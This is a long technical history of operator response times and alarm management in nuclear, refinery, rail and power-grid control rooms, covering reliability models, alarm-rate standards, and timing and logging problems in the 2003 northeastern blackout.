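After comparing the simulator and field data, the Oak Ridge researchers concluded that time alone was an unsatisfactory basis for assigning a task to an operator. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) argued that although too little time may guarantee failure, operators can still fail when they have enough. It proposed replacing the fixed time limits with a computer model, the Operator Personnel Performance Simulation (OPPS).

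OPPS simulates an operator's response to an event in four stages: detecting the disturbance, working out what to do, operating the equipment and recovering from any errors. The user enters details such as the time until the alarm, the number of controls to move, the number of procedures and whether operators have trained for the event. The program draws a time for each step from a probability distribution and repeats the event many times (2,000 in one example). The output is a distribution of the time taken to complete the required actions correctly. A regulator could require, for instance, that 99 percent of the simulated runs finish before the plant reaches its design limit.

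The recovery stage made the model more realistic than a count of errors. Kozinsky and colleagues found that operators made many errors but also corrected many of them. If a crew moves the wrong switch and corrects it 20 seconds later, the effect on the plant is a delay. This is another reason to measure latency until a correct override takes effect, rather than until the first command.

For a relief valve failure, the predictions from OPPS generally agreed with response times from real plants. One type of event is limited evidence, and Kozinsky and colleagues called for thorough validation before any regulator used the model. OPPS also treated the plant as a simple time delay, so a wrong action could use up time but could not make the accident develop faster, the way cutting back cooling water did at Three Mile Island. The model also did not represent how crew members work together.

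### Time-reliability curves

Other analysts were also replacing fixed limits with probabilities. A time-reliability curve gives the probability that a crew has not yet acted correctly by a given time. It starts near 100 percent at the first cue and falls as more crews act. Analysts need such curves for probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different combinations of equipment failure and human error would damage a reactor.

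Many curves use the lognormal distribution, which Rasmussen and Timmermann had already found in the times their operators took to silence an alarm bell. The formula is:

P(no correct action by t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T½)/σ)

- t is the time since the first cue. To find the probability of acting too late, the analyst sets it equal to the time available.
- T½ is the median response time, by which half the crews have acted.
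- ln is the natural logarithm.
- σ is again the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, so a larger σ means that crews differ more.
- Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point.

If the median is 5 minutes and the crew has 15 minutes, the ratio t/T½ is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10. With σ = 0.5, dividing the logarithm by σ gives 2.20, and 1.4 percent of a bell curve lies above that point. With σ = 0.8, the result is 1.37, and 8.5 percent lies above it. The typical crew is equally fast in both cases, but failure is six times as likely in the second because more crews are very slow.

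The difference directly affects the risk estimate. If an equipment failure that only the operators can correct happens once in 10,000 years, the estimated rate of unrecovered failures is 1.4 per million years with σ = 0.5 and 8.5 per million years with σ = 0.8. By the same formula, reducing the crew's probability of failure to 1 percent would require about 16 minutes with the smaller σ and about 32 minutes with the larger.

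For the loss of condenser vacuum, the published Oak Ridge percentiles imply a median of 185 seconds and a σ of about 0.45. The formula then gives a 14 percent probability that a team had taken no correct action after five minutes, the limit in the draft standard. It predicts that two or three of the 19 teams with a recorded time would exceed that limit, and 4 did in the exercises. The sample is too small to show whether the curve is accurate for long response times, where the failures occur. The formula also assumes that every team eventually acts correctly, so it needs a separate allowance for teams that never do.

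### The Human Cognitive Reliability model

The curve's accuracy depends on its median and σ, and in the early 1980s analysts took both largely from expert judgment. The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model was meant to make the choice of these values more systematic. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, developed it in 1984, according to the transcript of a later NRC meeting.

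HCR has three curves, one for each of the three kinds of mental work that Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. Skill-based work, such as controlling a water level by hand, is so well practiced that it is almost automatic. In rule-based work, the operator recognizes a situation and follows a procedure for it. In knowledge-based work, no procedure covers the situation, so the operator has to reason from an understanding of the plant. The analyst decides which kind an action is, estimates its median time, and adjusts for conditions such as stress or poor displays.

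Dividing each time by the median lets HCR use one curve for many actions, on the assumption that actions of the same kind differ in their typical speed but have the same spread around it. The Oak Ridge data give some reason to doubt this assumption. All ten faults had written procedures, so none clearly called for knowledge-based work, yet the percentiles imply values of σ from about 0.45 for the loss of vacuum to about 1.3 for the loss of shutdown cooling. The two remaining curves, for skill-based and rule-based work, could hardly cover a range that wide.

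*Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (Weston, Whitehead and Graves, 1987) tested expert judgment at the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois. Instructors and operators rated how hard it would be to recognize each problem and choose the right response, and the researchers then timed operating crews on a simulator. The ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the times. This result does not directly refute HCR, which asks analysts to judge the type of mental work rather than its difficulty. But Weston and colleagues considered it significant for every method that relies mainly on judgment.

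They dropped the ratings and grouped the actions by what operators had to do. One group, for example, contained cases where the crew had to start a system by hand before it would start automatically. They combined the times within a group only if statistical tests supported it, and fitted a lognormal curve to each group, which gave ten curves based on measured times. An analyst still has to judge which group a new action belongs to, but that judgment is easier to check than an opinion about what kind of thinking the action needs.

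### The Operator Reliability Experiments

EPRI tested HCR, a model it had developed, in a program of simulator studies called the Operator Reliability Experiments. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988) reported in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program* that the model's basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and needed more work. After that finding, there was little reason to use the original three curves without checking them against measured times.

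The model survived in a later version, HCR/ORE, which takes the second half of its name from the experiments and uses the lognormal formula given above. The NRC evaluated it, among other methods, in 2006. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024), which draws on experiments by Japanese utilities and reactor makers, warns that curves based on measured times depend on the accident scenario and the type of crew. Using a σ from another plant's simulator therefore assumes that the two plants have similar crews and faults.

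### The standard of 1984 and its revision

While this research continued, the draft N660 became a formal standard, ANS-58.8. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) kept the drafts' basic method. A designer could rely on an operator action in the safety analysis only if it met the time tests. Otherwise, the designer had to automate the action or redesign the system.

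*Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a 1991 conference paper, describes the ANS group's review of whether newer data supported the time tests, or whether the tests or even the philosophy behind them had to change. The NRC followed the work closely because it hoped to use the new edition to settle its long-standing question about operator actions.

The Operator Reliability Experiments supplied much of the evidence. Moieni, Spurgin and Spurgin (1992), in *Use of simulator data on operator response times to support revision*, reanalyzed the experiments' times and added new ones that plant simulators had recorded automatically. They sorted the data to match the two time tests, for both main types of US reactor, and recommended possible changes to both tests' definitions. The experiments thus provided both a check on HCR and times for the design standard.

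ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), which replaced an earlier edition, applies to accidents that shut the reactor down automatically. Its stated aim is to give operators intervals within the range of "empirically valid response times". This was real progress, because work on the standard had started in 1973 from a ten-minute rule with no written basis.

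The intervals in the 1994 edition are minimum times that a plant's design must provide, and the standard warns against using them to set the actual times in procedures or training. A plant could therefore meet the standard without timing its own crew on a given action. The 2019 edition addresses this gap with methods for validating individual actions.

The NRC never turned these time tests into a general requirement to automate. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff estimated in 1982 what new criteria might achieve. They assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. They estimated that upgrading the country's plants would cost the industry and the NRC about $72 million. The staff gave the issue medium priority, but admitted that a more rigorous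 analysis could change the cost-benefit balance by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. Its staff concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and a risk study of every operating plant had dealt with the concern. The new procedures probably affect latency most directly. Operators following them respond to symptoms such as a falling water level, so they can start protecting the reactor before they know what has failed.

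## Alarm overload and slower response, 1994 to the 2010s

On the morning of Sunday, July 24, 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. All the Pembroke Cracking Company's units on the site also shut down, except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the trouble began, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from the cracker's flare system and exploded. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

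The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, investigated and reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line. The flare system could not handle liquid, and a pipe at its drum failed. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had misled operators in much the same way.

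HSE also found that the operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms. Their screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, lists poor prioritization of alarms and delayed responses as further causes.

The accident doesn't give a usable override latency, because the five hours are counted from the storm and not from the first sign that the vessel was filling. As at Three Mile Island, nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the alarms. To isolate their effect, researchers had to run experiments that varied only the alarm rate. Industry set its limits on alarm load more than ten years before it had results from such experiments.

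### Limits on alarm load

The limits on alarm rates started from a survey of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries, which Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for HSE. In 1998 they concluded that one alarm in ten minutes was very likely to be acceptable, according to the trade report *White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs* (2018). EEMUA drew heavily on their work for its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, first published in 1999.

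The values below are from the guide's 2013 edition, as they appear in the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016). All rates are per ten minutes.

| Measure | Value | EEMUA's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average rate | Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 2 | Manageable |
| | 5 | Likely to be over-demanding |
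| | Over 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Alarms in ten minutes of an upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Over 100 | Excessive, and operators are likely to abandon the alarm system |
| Average number of standing alarms | Under 10 | Target |

The figure of 5 corrects what is almost certainly a misprint. The Energy Institute gives "two alarms per two minutes" at that level, which would be the same as one a minute. One alarm per two minutes fits the scale and matches the 1999 edition, which put the level at five in ten minutes.

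EEMUA defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. A standing alarm stays active after the operator acknowledges it. Standing alarms don't add to the alarm rate, but they fill the alarm list and the plant diagrams, where they can hide a new alarm.

The fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) still has tables for the long-term average, upsets and standing alarms. It also describes four states of an alarm system: overloaded, reactive, stable and robust. The 2013 edition changed how plants should calculate their results, and *EEMUA 191 implications of revision 3 on KPIs* warns that comparing them with older figures is meaningful only if both use the same method. A plant that reports its alarm load should therefore name the edition it followed.

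The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the US standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. ISA has since reported that its committee was beginning a third revision. The standard's values are close to EEMUA's. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives them as one or two alarms in ten minutes during steady operation, and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. The international counterpart, IEC 62682, is in its second edition (IEC, 2022).

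Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* lists the targets that a typical plant report contains, with a second set of limits at which the plant should act:

- The average should be one or two alarms in ten minutes, with action above three.
- The system should be in flood less than 1 percent of the time, with action above 5 percent.

One percent of a day is about 14 minutes, so a plant could meet the flood target and still have a serious flood every day.

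An average alarm rate is a poor measure of floods. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so 144 alarms a day is an average of one per period, right at the acceptable level. The average would be the same if 100 of those alarms arrived within ten minutes. Counting in fixed periods can also split a flood in two. If nine alarms arrive in the last five minutes of one period and nine more in the first five minutes of the next, neither period has more than ten, although the operator received 18 in ten minutes. Counting over a moving ten-minute window avoids this error.

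Plants can also lower their alarm counts in ways that harm the operator's response. The Energy Institute describes a common remedy for an alarm that sounds too often, which is to raise its temperature, pressure or flow set point. But a later alarm leaves the operator less time to respond. In Akintoye and Harrow's compressor example, raising the set point from 80°C to 90°C would cut the time available by a quarter if the temperature rose steadily. The most important alarms also tend to be rare, so a program that works through the ten most frequent alarms may never review them.

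### Timing people at different alarm rates

Real plants often exceeded these limits. Chemical Processing reports a study of 37 operator consoles that found a monthly average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes during normal operation, and an HSE study that found five per ten minutes. Yet nobody had shown by experiment that people respond more slowly at the alarm rates EEMUA had chosen. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation suppliers, commissioned Louisiana State University to test this.

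The university first tested engineering and construction management students, who handled alarms on a pipeline simulator. They received 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. One display listed the alarms in order of arrival and colored them by priority, and another grouped them by priority.

The students' response times did not differ among rates of 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms in ten minutes. At 20, the students responded significantly more slowly, though less so when the display grouped the alarms. The slowdown therefore began somewhere between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, a range that EEMUA's bands for upsets do not cover. The students answered high-priority alarms faster than the others by letting low-priority ones wait.

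In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) measured response time, acknowledgment time and accuracy in a pipeline experiment. Again, results at 20 alarms in ten minutes differed from those at every other rate, and the type of display mattered at 20. They recommended no more than one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by category. This is probably the full academic report of the student experiment, since Craig Harvey also coauthored the earlier article and the design looks the same, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent result.

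Students working for ten minutes do not represent a refinery crew well, and a third of their alarms were high priority, far more than a well-designed system would produce. The university therefore tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers in 60-minute sessions, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Of these alarms, 5 percent were high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low, as EEMUA and ISA recommend.

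The professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a queue formed because they had to spend more time assessing new alarms. They still handled high- and medium-priority alarms in about the same time as before, but spent less time on low-priority ones.

Grouping the alarms helped the professionals less than it had helped the students, although 80 percent of the professionals preferred it. This may be because the professionals had more experience, or because they saw fewer high-priority alarms. A professional who received 30 alarms in ten minutes saw one or two with high priority, while a student who received only 10 saw about three. Grouping may help mainly when many urgent alarms arrive close together.

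The professionals also repeated part of the student experiment. At 10 alarms in ten minutes the two groups performed about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A test of override latency under light load could therefore miss the benefit of experience entirely. It could also miss the benefit of training or a better display.

Chemical Processing concludes that the EEMUA and ISA limits are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. The evidence supports this only for operators who have nothing else to do, because the researchers left out monitoring, telephone calls and paperwork to find the upper limit for alarms alone. The article also omits the number of participants and the spread of their times, so it is hard to judge how much another group's results might differ.

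### How the queue grows

The queue at 30 alarms follows from simple arithmetic:

30 alarms × 26 seconds = 780 seconds of work in every 600 seconds

The operator falls behind by 180 seconds, or about seven alarms, every ten minutes. If the operator handles alarms in the order they arrive, each new alarm waits 0.3 minutes for every minute the flood has lasted.

| Time since the flood began | Alarms waiting | Wait for a new alarm |
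|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 9 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 42 | 18 minutes |

This wait is part of the override latency, because latency is measured from when the alarm reaches the console. Suppose a fault leaves the operator five minutes to act. If its alarm arrived about 15 minutes or more into the flood, those five minutes would run out before the operator had finished handling it, even though the work still took only 26 seconds. Average handling time therefore understates latency during a flood unless it includes the wait.

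At 15 alarms in ten minutes, the professionals needed 15 × 19 = 285 seconds, less than half of their time. If we assume that the time per alarm increased linearly between the two measured rates, 25 alarms would take 592 seconds, leaving the operator only eight seconds. This is consistent with a queue forming at 30 alarms.

Alarms in a real upset arrive in bursts. More than 60 appeared within a few seconds at PG&E's Milpitas terminal before the San Bruno explosion. One person spending 26 seconds on each alarm would need 26 minutes to work through 60, even if no more arrived.

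Six of the 30 alarms have high or medium priority, and handling them takes only 156 seconds in ten minutes. An operator who always takes them first never falls behind on them, so the whole delay falls on the other 24 alarms. This is a good strategy if the priorities are right, but if the first sign of a serious fault has low priority, it may wait longer than any other alarm on the list.

The calculation is based on an operator who handles alarms one by one, but experienced operators often don't. According to the Energy Institute, some look for patterns of alarms that identify a type of event, then respond to that event. One diagnosis can deal with 20 alarms at once, and the queue would then be much shorter than calculated. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the operator would respond wrongly to all of them, and the Energy Institute warns that people tend to look for evidence that supports their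 first diagnosis.

Other tasks make the queue longer. EEMUA recommends that operators spend no more than a third of their time on alarms, which is 200 seconds in ten minutes. At 19 seconds each, they could handle 10 or 11 alarms in that time, close to the number that defines a flood. EEMUA set its threshold before these measurements existed, so it did not derive the number this way, but the agreement suggests that ten alarms in ten minutes is a sensible limit for an operator who also has other tasks.

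Operators may also stop working through the list altogether. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, where many gas alarms went off at once on April 20, 2010. The operator on duty had 18 months' experience and no clearly defined action to take for multiple gas alarms, and had not sounded the general alarm by the time the gas exploded. Eleven people died. Measuring seconds per alarm is of little use in a case like this, because the operator's difficulty was deciding what the alarms together required.

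### Eighteen seconds at Ladbroke Grove

On October 5, 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit a high-speed train coming the other way. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticized the signaller in the control room for taking 18 seconds to respond to the alarm.

The signaller's workstation had logged the events:

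| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:29 | An alarm shows the commuter train on the track beyond the red signal |
| 08:08:36 | An alarm shows the train on the next section of track |
| 08:08:49 | An alarm shows the train on the section after that |
| 08:08:50 | The trains collide |

If the time is counted from the first alarm, the signaller responded about three seconds before the collision. Cullen accepted that a faster response could not have prevented the crash. By the definitions used for control rooms, the time margin was negative whatever the signaller did, so the 18 seconds cannot be used to judge whether the response was competent.

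*Modelling of human alarm handling response times* (Stanton and Baber, 2008) examines how long operators should take to respond to an alarm. It divides alarm handling into stages and gives times for each, taken from 13 published papers on aviation, nuclear power and process control.

| Stage | Shortest time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Accept it by pressing a key | 1 | 7 |
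| Analyze it | 2 | 6 |
| Investigate the cause | 6 | 30 |
| Correct the problem | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 17 | 90 |

Noticing and accepting an alarm took only 10 to 12 percent of the total time. The 3.6 seconds that Rasmussen and Timmermann measured for silencing a bell was therefore not a fair standard for a signaller.

Stanton and Baber then modelled this response with critical path analysis, a method from project planning. They split the response into small steps, such as hearing the alarm tone, searching the screen, choosing a response and moving the cursor. They gave each step a time and classed it as visual, auditory, mental, manual or spoken. They took the times from published research, except those for speech. For example, they timed the spoken warning that a train had passed a red signal by averaging ten repetitions. Two visual steps must follow each other because a person can't look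 in two places at once, but a person can look and listen at the same time. The modelled response time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. It came to 18.6 seconds, which they rounded to 19. Pressing the acknowledge key was not on that chain, so a faster key press would not have shortened the response.

Stanton and Baber concluded that the signaller's response was "not just reasonable, but commendable". But the close match between 17, 18 and 19 seconds is less impressive than it looks. The 17 seconds is the sum of the shortest times from different studies, and the same studies allow a total of up to 90. The critical path model also used the shortest published times. When they changed the order of two actions, so that the signaller sent a stop message before changing a signal, the model gave 24 seconds. They kept the shorter version, already knowing that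 the signaller had taken 18 seconds. That choice has some support, because there was no evidence that the signaller had sent an emergency stop message to the commuter train.

The models are better evidence of a minimum response time than of a typical one. They show that a person who has to investigate before acting can hardly finish in much less than 17 seconds, so a designer who allows only 10 should automate the action. To learn how long a typical signaller would take, researchers would have to time many signallers on the same event.

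The alarm system probably slowed the response. All four alarm categories had the same sound, so the signaller had to search the screen to find out what had happened. Only about 1 percent of alarms required any action. The signaller told the inquiry that in every earlier case the train had stopped within the safety zone beyond the signal, and that this one seemed likely to stop too. Stanton and Baber thought it likely that the signaller changed this diagnosis when the next alarm came, seven seconds later. If so, the response took 11 seconds from the first alarm that made the danger clear. Alarm counts don't measure this effect, because operators can learn that alarms rarely matter even when the alarm rate is low.

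### Measuring the load on the operator

The number of alarms measures what reaches the console. The same 20 alarms may be much harder for one operator to handle than for another, so researchers also measure the load on each operator, in three main ways.

The best-known rating scale is NASA-TLX, which the US space agency developed. After a task, the operator gives a rating from 0 to 100 for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the task went. The operator then compares these six factors in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and each factor's weight is the number of times the operator chose it:

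workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

The questionnaire is cheap and does not interrupt the work. But a single score for an hour combines 10 minutes of alarm flood with 50 quiet minutes, and it depends on what operators remember. They can't account for alarms they never noticed, so a crew that missed the main problem may report a moderate workload.

A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity during the work. The operator might press a button whenever a lamp lights, much as with the HORATIO device of the 1960s, and slower presses suggest that the main job is taking up more attention. However, the extra task adds to the load it is supposed to measure. In a real emergency, a sensible operator will ignore the lamp, so the researcher can tell that the operator was busy but can't measure how busy.

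Physical signs such as heart rate and pupil size give a continuous record and require nothing from the operator, but they also respond to things other than mental workload. Walking to a back panel raises the heart rate, a brighter screen narrows the pupils, and fear can produce much the same readings as hard mental work. These measures are most useful for comparing the same person at different alarm rates in the same room, and least useful for comparing different control rooms.

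None of the three shows whether the operator is doing the right thing, so a test still has to record latency and correctness separately.

EEMUA's guide measures the operator's experience with the Alarm Usefulness Questionnaire. Operators place each alarm in one of five categories: it led to an action, it led to a check, they noted it, it was of little use, or it was a nuisance. A weighted average gives the plant a score, which should be below 2.0. Bransby and Jenkinson, who introduced the questionnaire, called the weights "fairly arbitrary". Atkinson found that EEMUA's guide omitted this warning and that the 2013 edition presented the score as a benchmark without any caveat.

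Atkinson tested whether operators who receive the same alarm give it the same rating. Qualified operators at a British process plant, each with at least three years' experience, did one or both of two 90-minute exercises on a realistic simulator. Each exercise presented the same alarms in the same order to everyone who took it. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated 23 in the other.

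Atkinson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The two exercises gave 0.175 and 0.196. All 13 operators agreed that one alarm in the first exercise required action. For another alarm, two operators chose action, five chose a check, four noted it, one found it of little use and one called it a nuisance.

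Overload can't explain the disagreement, because only two to four alarms arrived in ten minutes. The questionnaire probably caused part of it. Its categories overlapped, since an operator who acts on an alarm has also checked and noted it, and nobody had trained the participants to tell them apart. Atkinson suggests that the alarms may also have been ambiguous. Low agreement would then be a useful warning about the alarm system, but a single plant can't easily measure it, because different operators rarely receive the same alarm in the same circumstances outside a simulator.

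The questionnaire is still in EEMUA's 2024 edition. A plant that uses it to choose alarms for removal should at least ask several operators about each one. If qualified operators cannot agree on whether an alarm calls for action, researchers testing override latency have to decide which alarms require an override, and which action is correct, before the first crew enters the simulator.

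## Lost and mistimed log entries, from the 2003 blackout to 2026

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the northeastern United States, the Midwest and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio on the grid of FirstEnergy, a utility whose control room used a computerized energy management system. The system's alarm and logging software had stopped working almost two hours before the failures spread to other regions. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island had fallen more than two hours behind, but FirstEnergy's alarm log recorded nothing after the software failed.

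The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives 14:14 as the time of the last valid alarm. According to FirstEnergy's analysis, the alarm process then stalled while handling one event, and the data waiting for it built up and overflowed its input buffers. The rest of the system generally continued to collect valid measurements, let operators control equipment, and send accurate data to neighboring organizations.

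| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm |
| 14:27:16 | Star-South Canton line trips and recloses, with no alarm or log entry at FirstEnergy |
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility, telephones about that trip |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin line trips |
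| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper line trips |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton line trips and stays out of service |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarm problem |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star line trips, and the cascade becomes difficult or impossible to stop |

When AEP called at 14:32, FirstEnergy's operator took an empty log as evidence that nothing had happened and dismissed the information because it did not match the control room's own tools.

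NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, found in its own final report of July 2004 that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the loss of alarms. The Task Force's times put the gap at 88 minutes, from the last alarm to 15:42. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that period, so their absence was itself a sign that something was wrong.

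A simple calculation shows how soon that warning was available. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of r per minute, then:

probability of no alarm in t minutes = e^(−rt)

If "scores" means at least 40 alarms in 90 minutes, r is at least 0.44 per minute, and at most about one 15-minute period in 800 would pass without an alarm by chance. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this. Even so, a program that checked for silence could have flagged a possible failure long before 15:42. A simpler safeguard, which FirstEnergy's system lacked, is to have another computer send a test entry every minute, so that a missing entry reveals a failure almost at once.

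Some of the surviving records were misleading. While both servers were down, from 14:54 to 15:08 and again from 15:46 to 15:59, many of the control room's strip charts kept running and plotted the last valid value as a flat line. This made the grid look steady, and an analyst who only counted readings would have found none missing.

The computer failures also slowed the operators' displays. New screens normally appeared within 1 to 3 seconds but sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. An operator who had to open three screens before acting could have spent almost three minutes waiting.

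The operators had about an hour between the Harding-Chamberlin trip and the Sammis-Star trip. NERC concluded that if they had known about the alarm failure, they could have found the first outage on displays that still worked and considered reclosing the line by hand as more lines failed. They never reclosed it, so the latency of that override has no end point. Its starting point is also uncertain, because the operators got no cue from the console and only partial cues from telephone calls.

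### Rebuilding the sequence from trusted events

Investigators had thousands of records from utilities and power plants, most of them time-stamped to the nearest second. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), a first timeline published four weeks after the blackout, explains that some stamps were wrong because the recording computer had become backlogged or because nobody had calibrated its clock to the national time standard. The investigators worked out which events had accurate stamps, then used them to check the times of other events, drawing on several sources for each.

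Mistimed entries are easier to correct than lost ones. If a trusted recorder logs a line trip at 16:10:38 and a second recorder logs the same disturbance at 16:10:44, the second clock is six seconds fast, and an investigator can subtract six seconds from its other entries. Another event that both recorders logged, some hours earlier or later, shows whether the clock was also drifting, as in the comparison of the two Three Mile Island clocks.

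No single correction works for all the timestamps from a backlog, because the error changes as the queue grows and shrinks. If the computer stamps each entry only when it reaches the front of the queue, the stamp is the latest time the event could have happened. The earliest possible time has to come from another source. For example, if a trusted clock recorded a line trip at 16:10:38 that caused a generator to shut down, and a backlogged computer stamped the shutdown 16:10:52, the generator shut down within those 14 seconds. Other records may narrow the range.

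The first timeline put the Sammis-Star trip at 16:06:03, six seconds later than the final reports did. A six-second error would hardly matter for an override with an hour available, but it matters a great deal in a cascade. The first timeline lists 15 numbered events between 16:10:38 and 16:10:45, so an error of that size in one clock could move an event from near the start of the list to near the end. Five of the events are stamped 16:10:41, and timestamps in whole seconds cannot show their order. NERC reported that the lack of synchronized recorders had made the reconstruction very difficult.

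### Notes that operators write later

An operator at FirstEnergy's western desk kept a handwritten log with a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or later. If the operator wrote it at 14:14, someone noticed the failure immediately and told nobody. Otherwise, the failure may have gone unnoticed for almost an hour and a half.

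The second explanation is more likely. When the alarm arrived at 14:14, nobody could have known it would be the last. An operator looking back through the alarm list would have seen that time at the end and could have copied it into the log. There is also no sign that the operator told colleagues, supervisors or computer staff about the problem at 14:14.

A handwritten note should include both the time of the event and the time of writing. An electronic logbook can add the time of writing automatically, and it should keep the original text when someone makes a correction. If a note lacks the time of writing, an analyst should not use it to mark the start or end of an override latency measurement.

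Operators' notes still belong in the record because they can contain reasons that automatic entries lack. A breaker log can show that someone opened a breaker, but not that the operator believed the line was already dead. Scoring the two kinds of entry separately is better because a plant can check automatic entries against a list of known events, but nobody can list all the thoughts that operators should have written down.

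Telephone recordings preserve what people said, and the equipment can date the calls. Recordings from FirstEnergy's control room helped the investigators establish what the operators knew. At 14:19, an operator and a caller discussed the failure of three remote connections, and at 14:25 an operator discussed the failure of the remote consoles. These calls were the control room's first clear hints of computer trouble, and they came from outside the failed system.

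### Where an entry can be lost or altered

An automatic entry passes through several stages on its way from the equipment to an investigator. Each can cause a different error.

1. A sensor or computer scans the equipment.
2. A device gives the event a time stamp, either at the equipment or on arrival at the control center.
3. The entry waits in a buffer.
4. It travels over a network.
5. A database stores it.
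6. The database keeps it for a limited time.

**The scan.** Grid control centers exchange live data every 2 to 4 seconds. A change that begins and ends between two scans leaves no entry unless equipment at the substation holds the change until the next scan. If a breaker opens for half a second and the scan comes every four seconds, the chance of catching it is:

0.5 ÷ 4 = 12.5 percent

The Star-South Canton line tripped at 15:41:33, reclosed, and tripped again at 15:41:35. A four-second scan could easily have recorded only one trip. Two breakers that open between the same two scans may also get the same timestamp, so the log would not show which opened first.

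A device at the equipment can stamp an event as it happens, but the stamp is only as accurate as the device's clock. A central computer stamps every entry from one clock, but the recorded time includes the delay before the message arrived. If breaker A opens 0.2 seconds before breaker B, but A's message takes 0.5 seconds to arrive and B's takes 0.1, the central computer will stamp B first, and an investigator could conclude that B's opening caused A's.

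**The buffer.** A buffer absorbs a short burst, but it overflows if entries keep arriving faster than the logger can write them:

time until the buffer is full = free space ÷ (arrival rate − writing rate)

share lost once it is full = 1 − (writing rate ÷ arrival rate)

If 500 entries arrive every second and the logger can write 100, a buffer with room for 2,000 fills in five seconds. After that, the logger loses 80 percent of new entries until the arrival rate falls. Doubling the buffer only delays the loss by five seconds. The entries that are kept spend up to 20 seconds in the original buffer, and if the logger stamps them as it writes them, their timestamps are late by the same amount.

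A full buffer may lose the operator's command if it discards new entries, or the first alarm if it discards old ones. Nobody can calculate the latency without both.

Network links can fail, and messages can arrive twice or out of order. If a substation stores its entries until a failed link returns, they arrive late but complete. Otherwise, the log has a gap. On August 14, 2003, data links to some of FirstEnergy's remote sites were down. FirstEnergy believed that some of its remote consoles failed because the data going to them had queued and overloaded their buffers.

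Many plant databases save a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount. This saves space but removes small early changes, which may include the first cue. A database that rounds times to whole seconds can also lose the order of events, even if the original device recorded it correctly. Shared logins often make it impossible to tell who sent a command, because they identify the workstation but not the operator using it.

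Recorders with a fixed memory overwrite their oldest entries. At 500 events a second, the Cyber Sciences recorder, which holds 8,192 events, would keep each entry for about 16 seconds. A recorder that keeps entries for days in normal operation can therefore lose them very quickly during a flood of events, when investigators most need the record.

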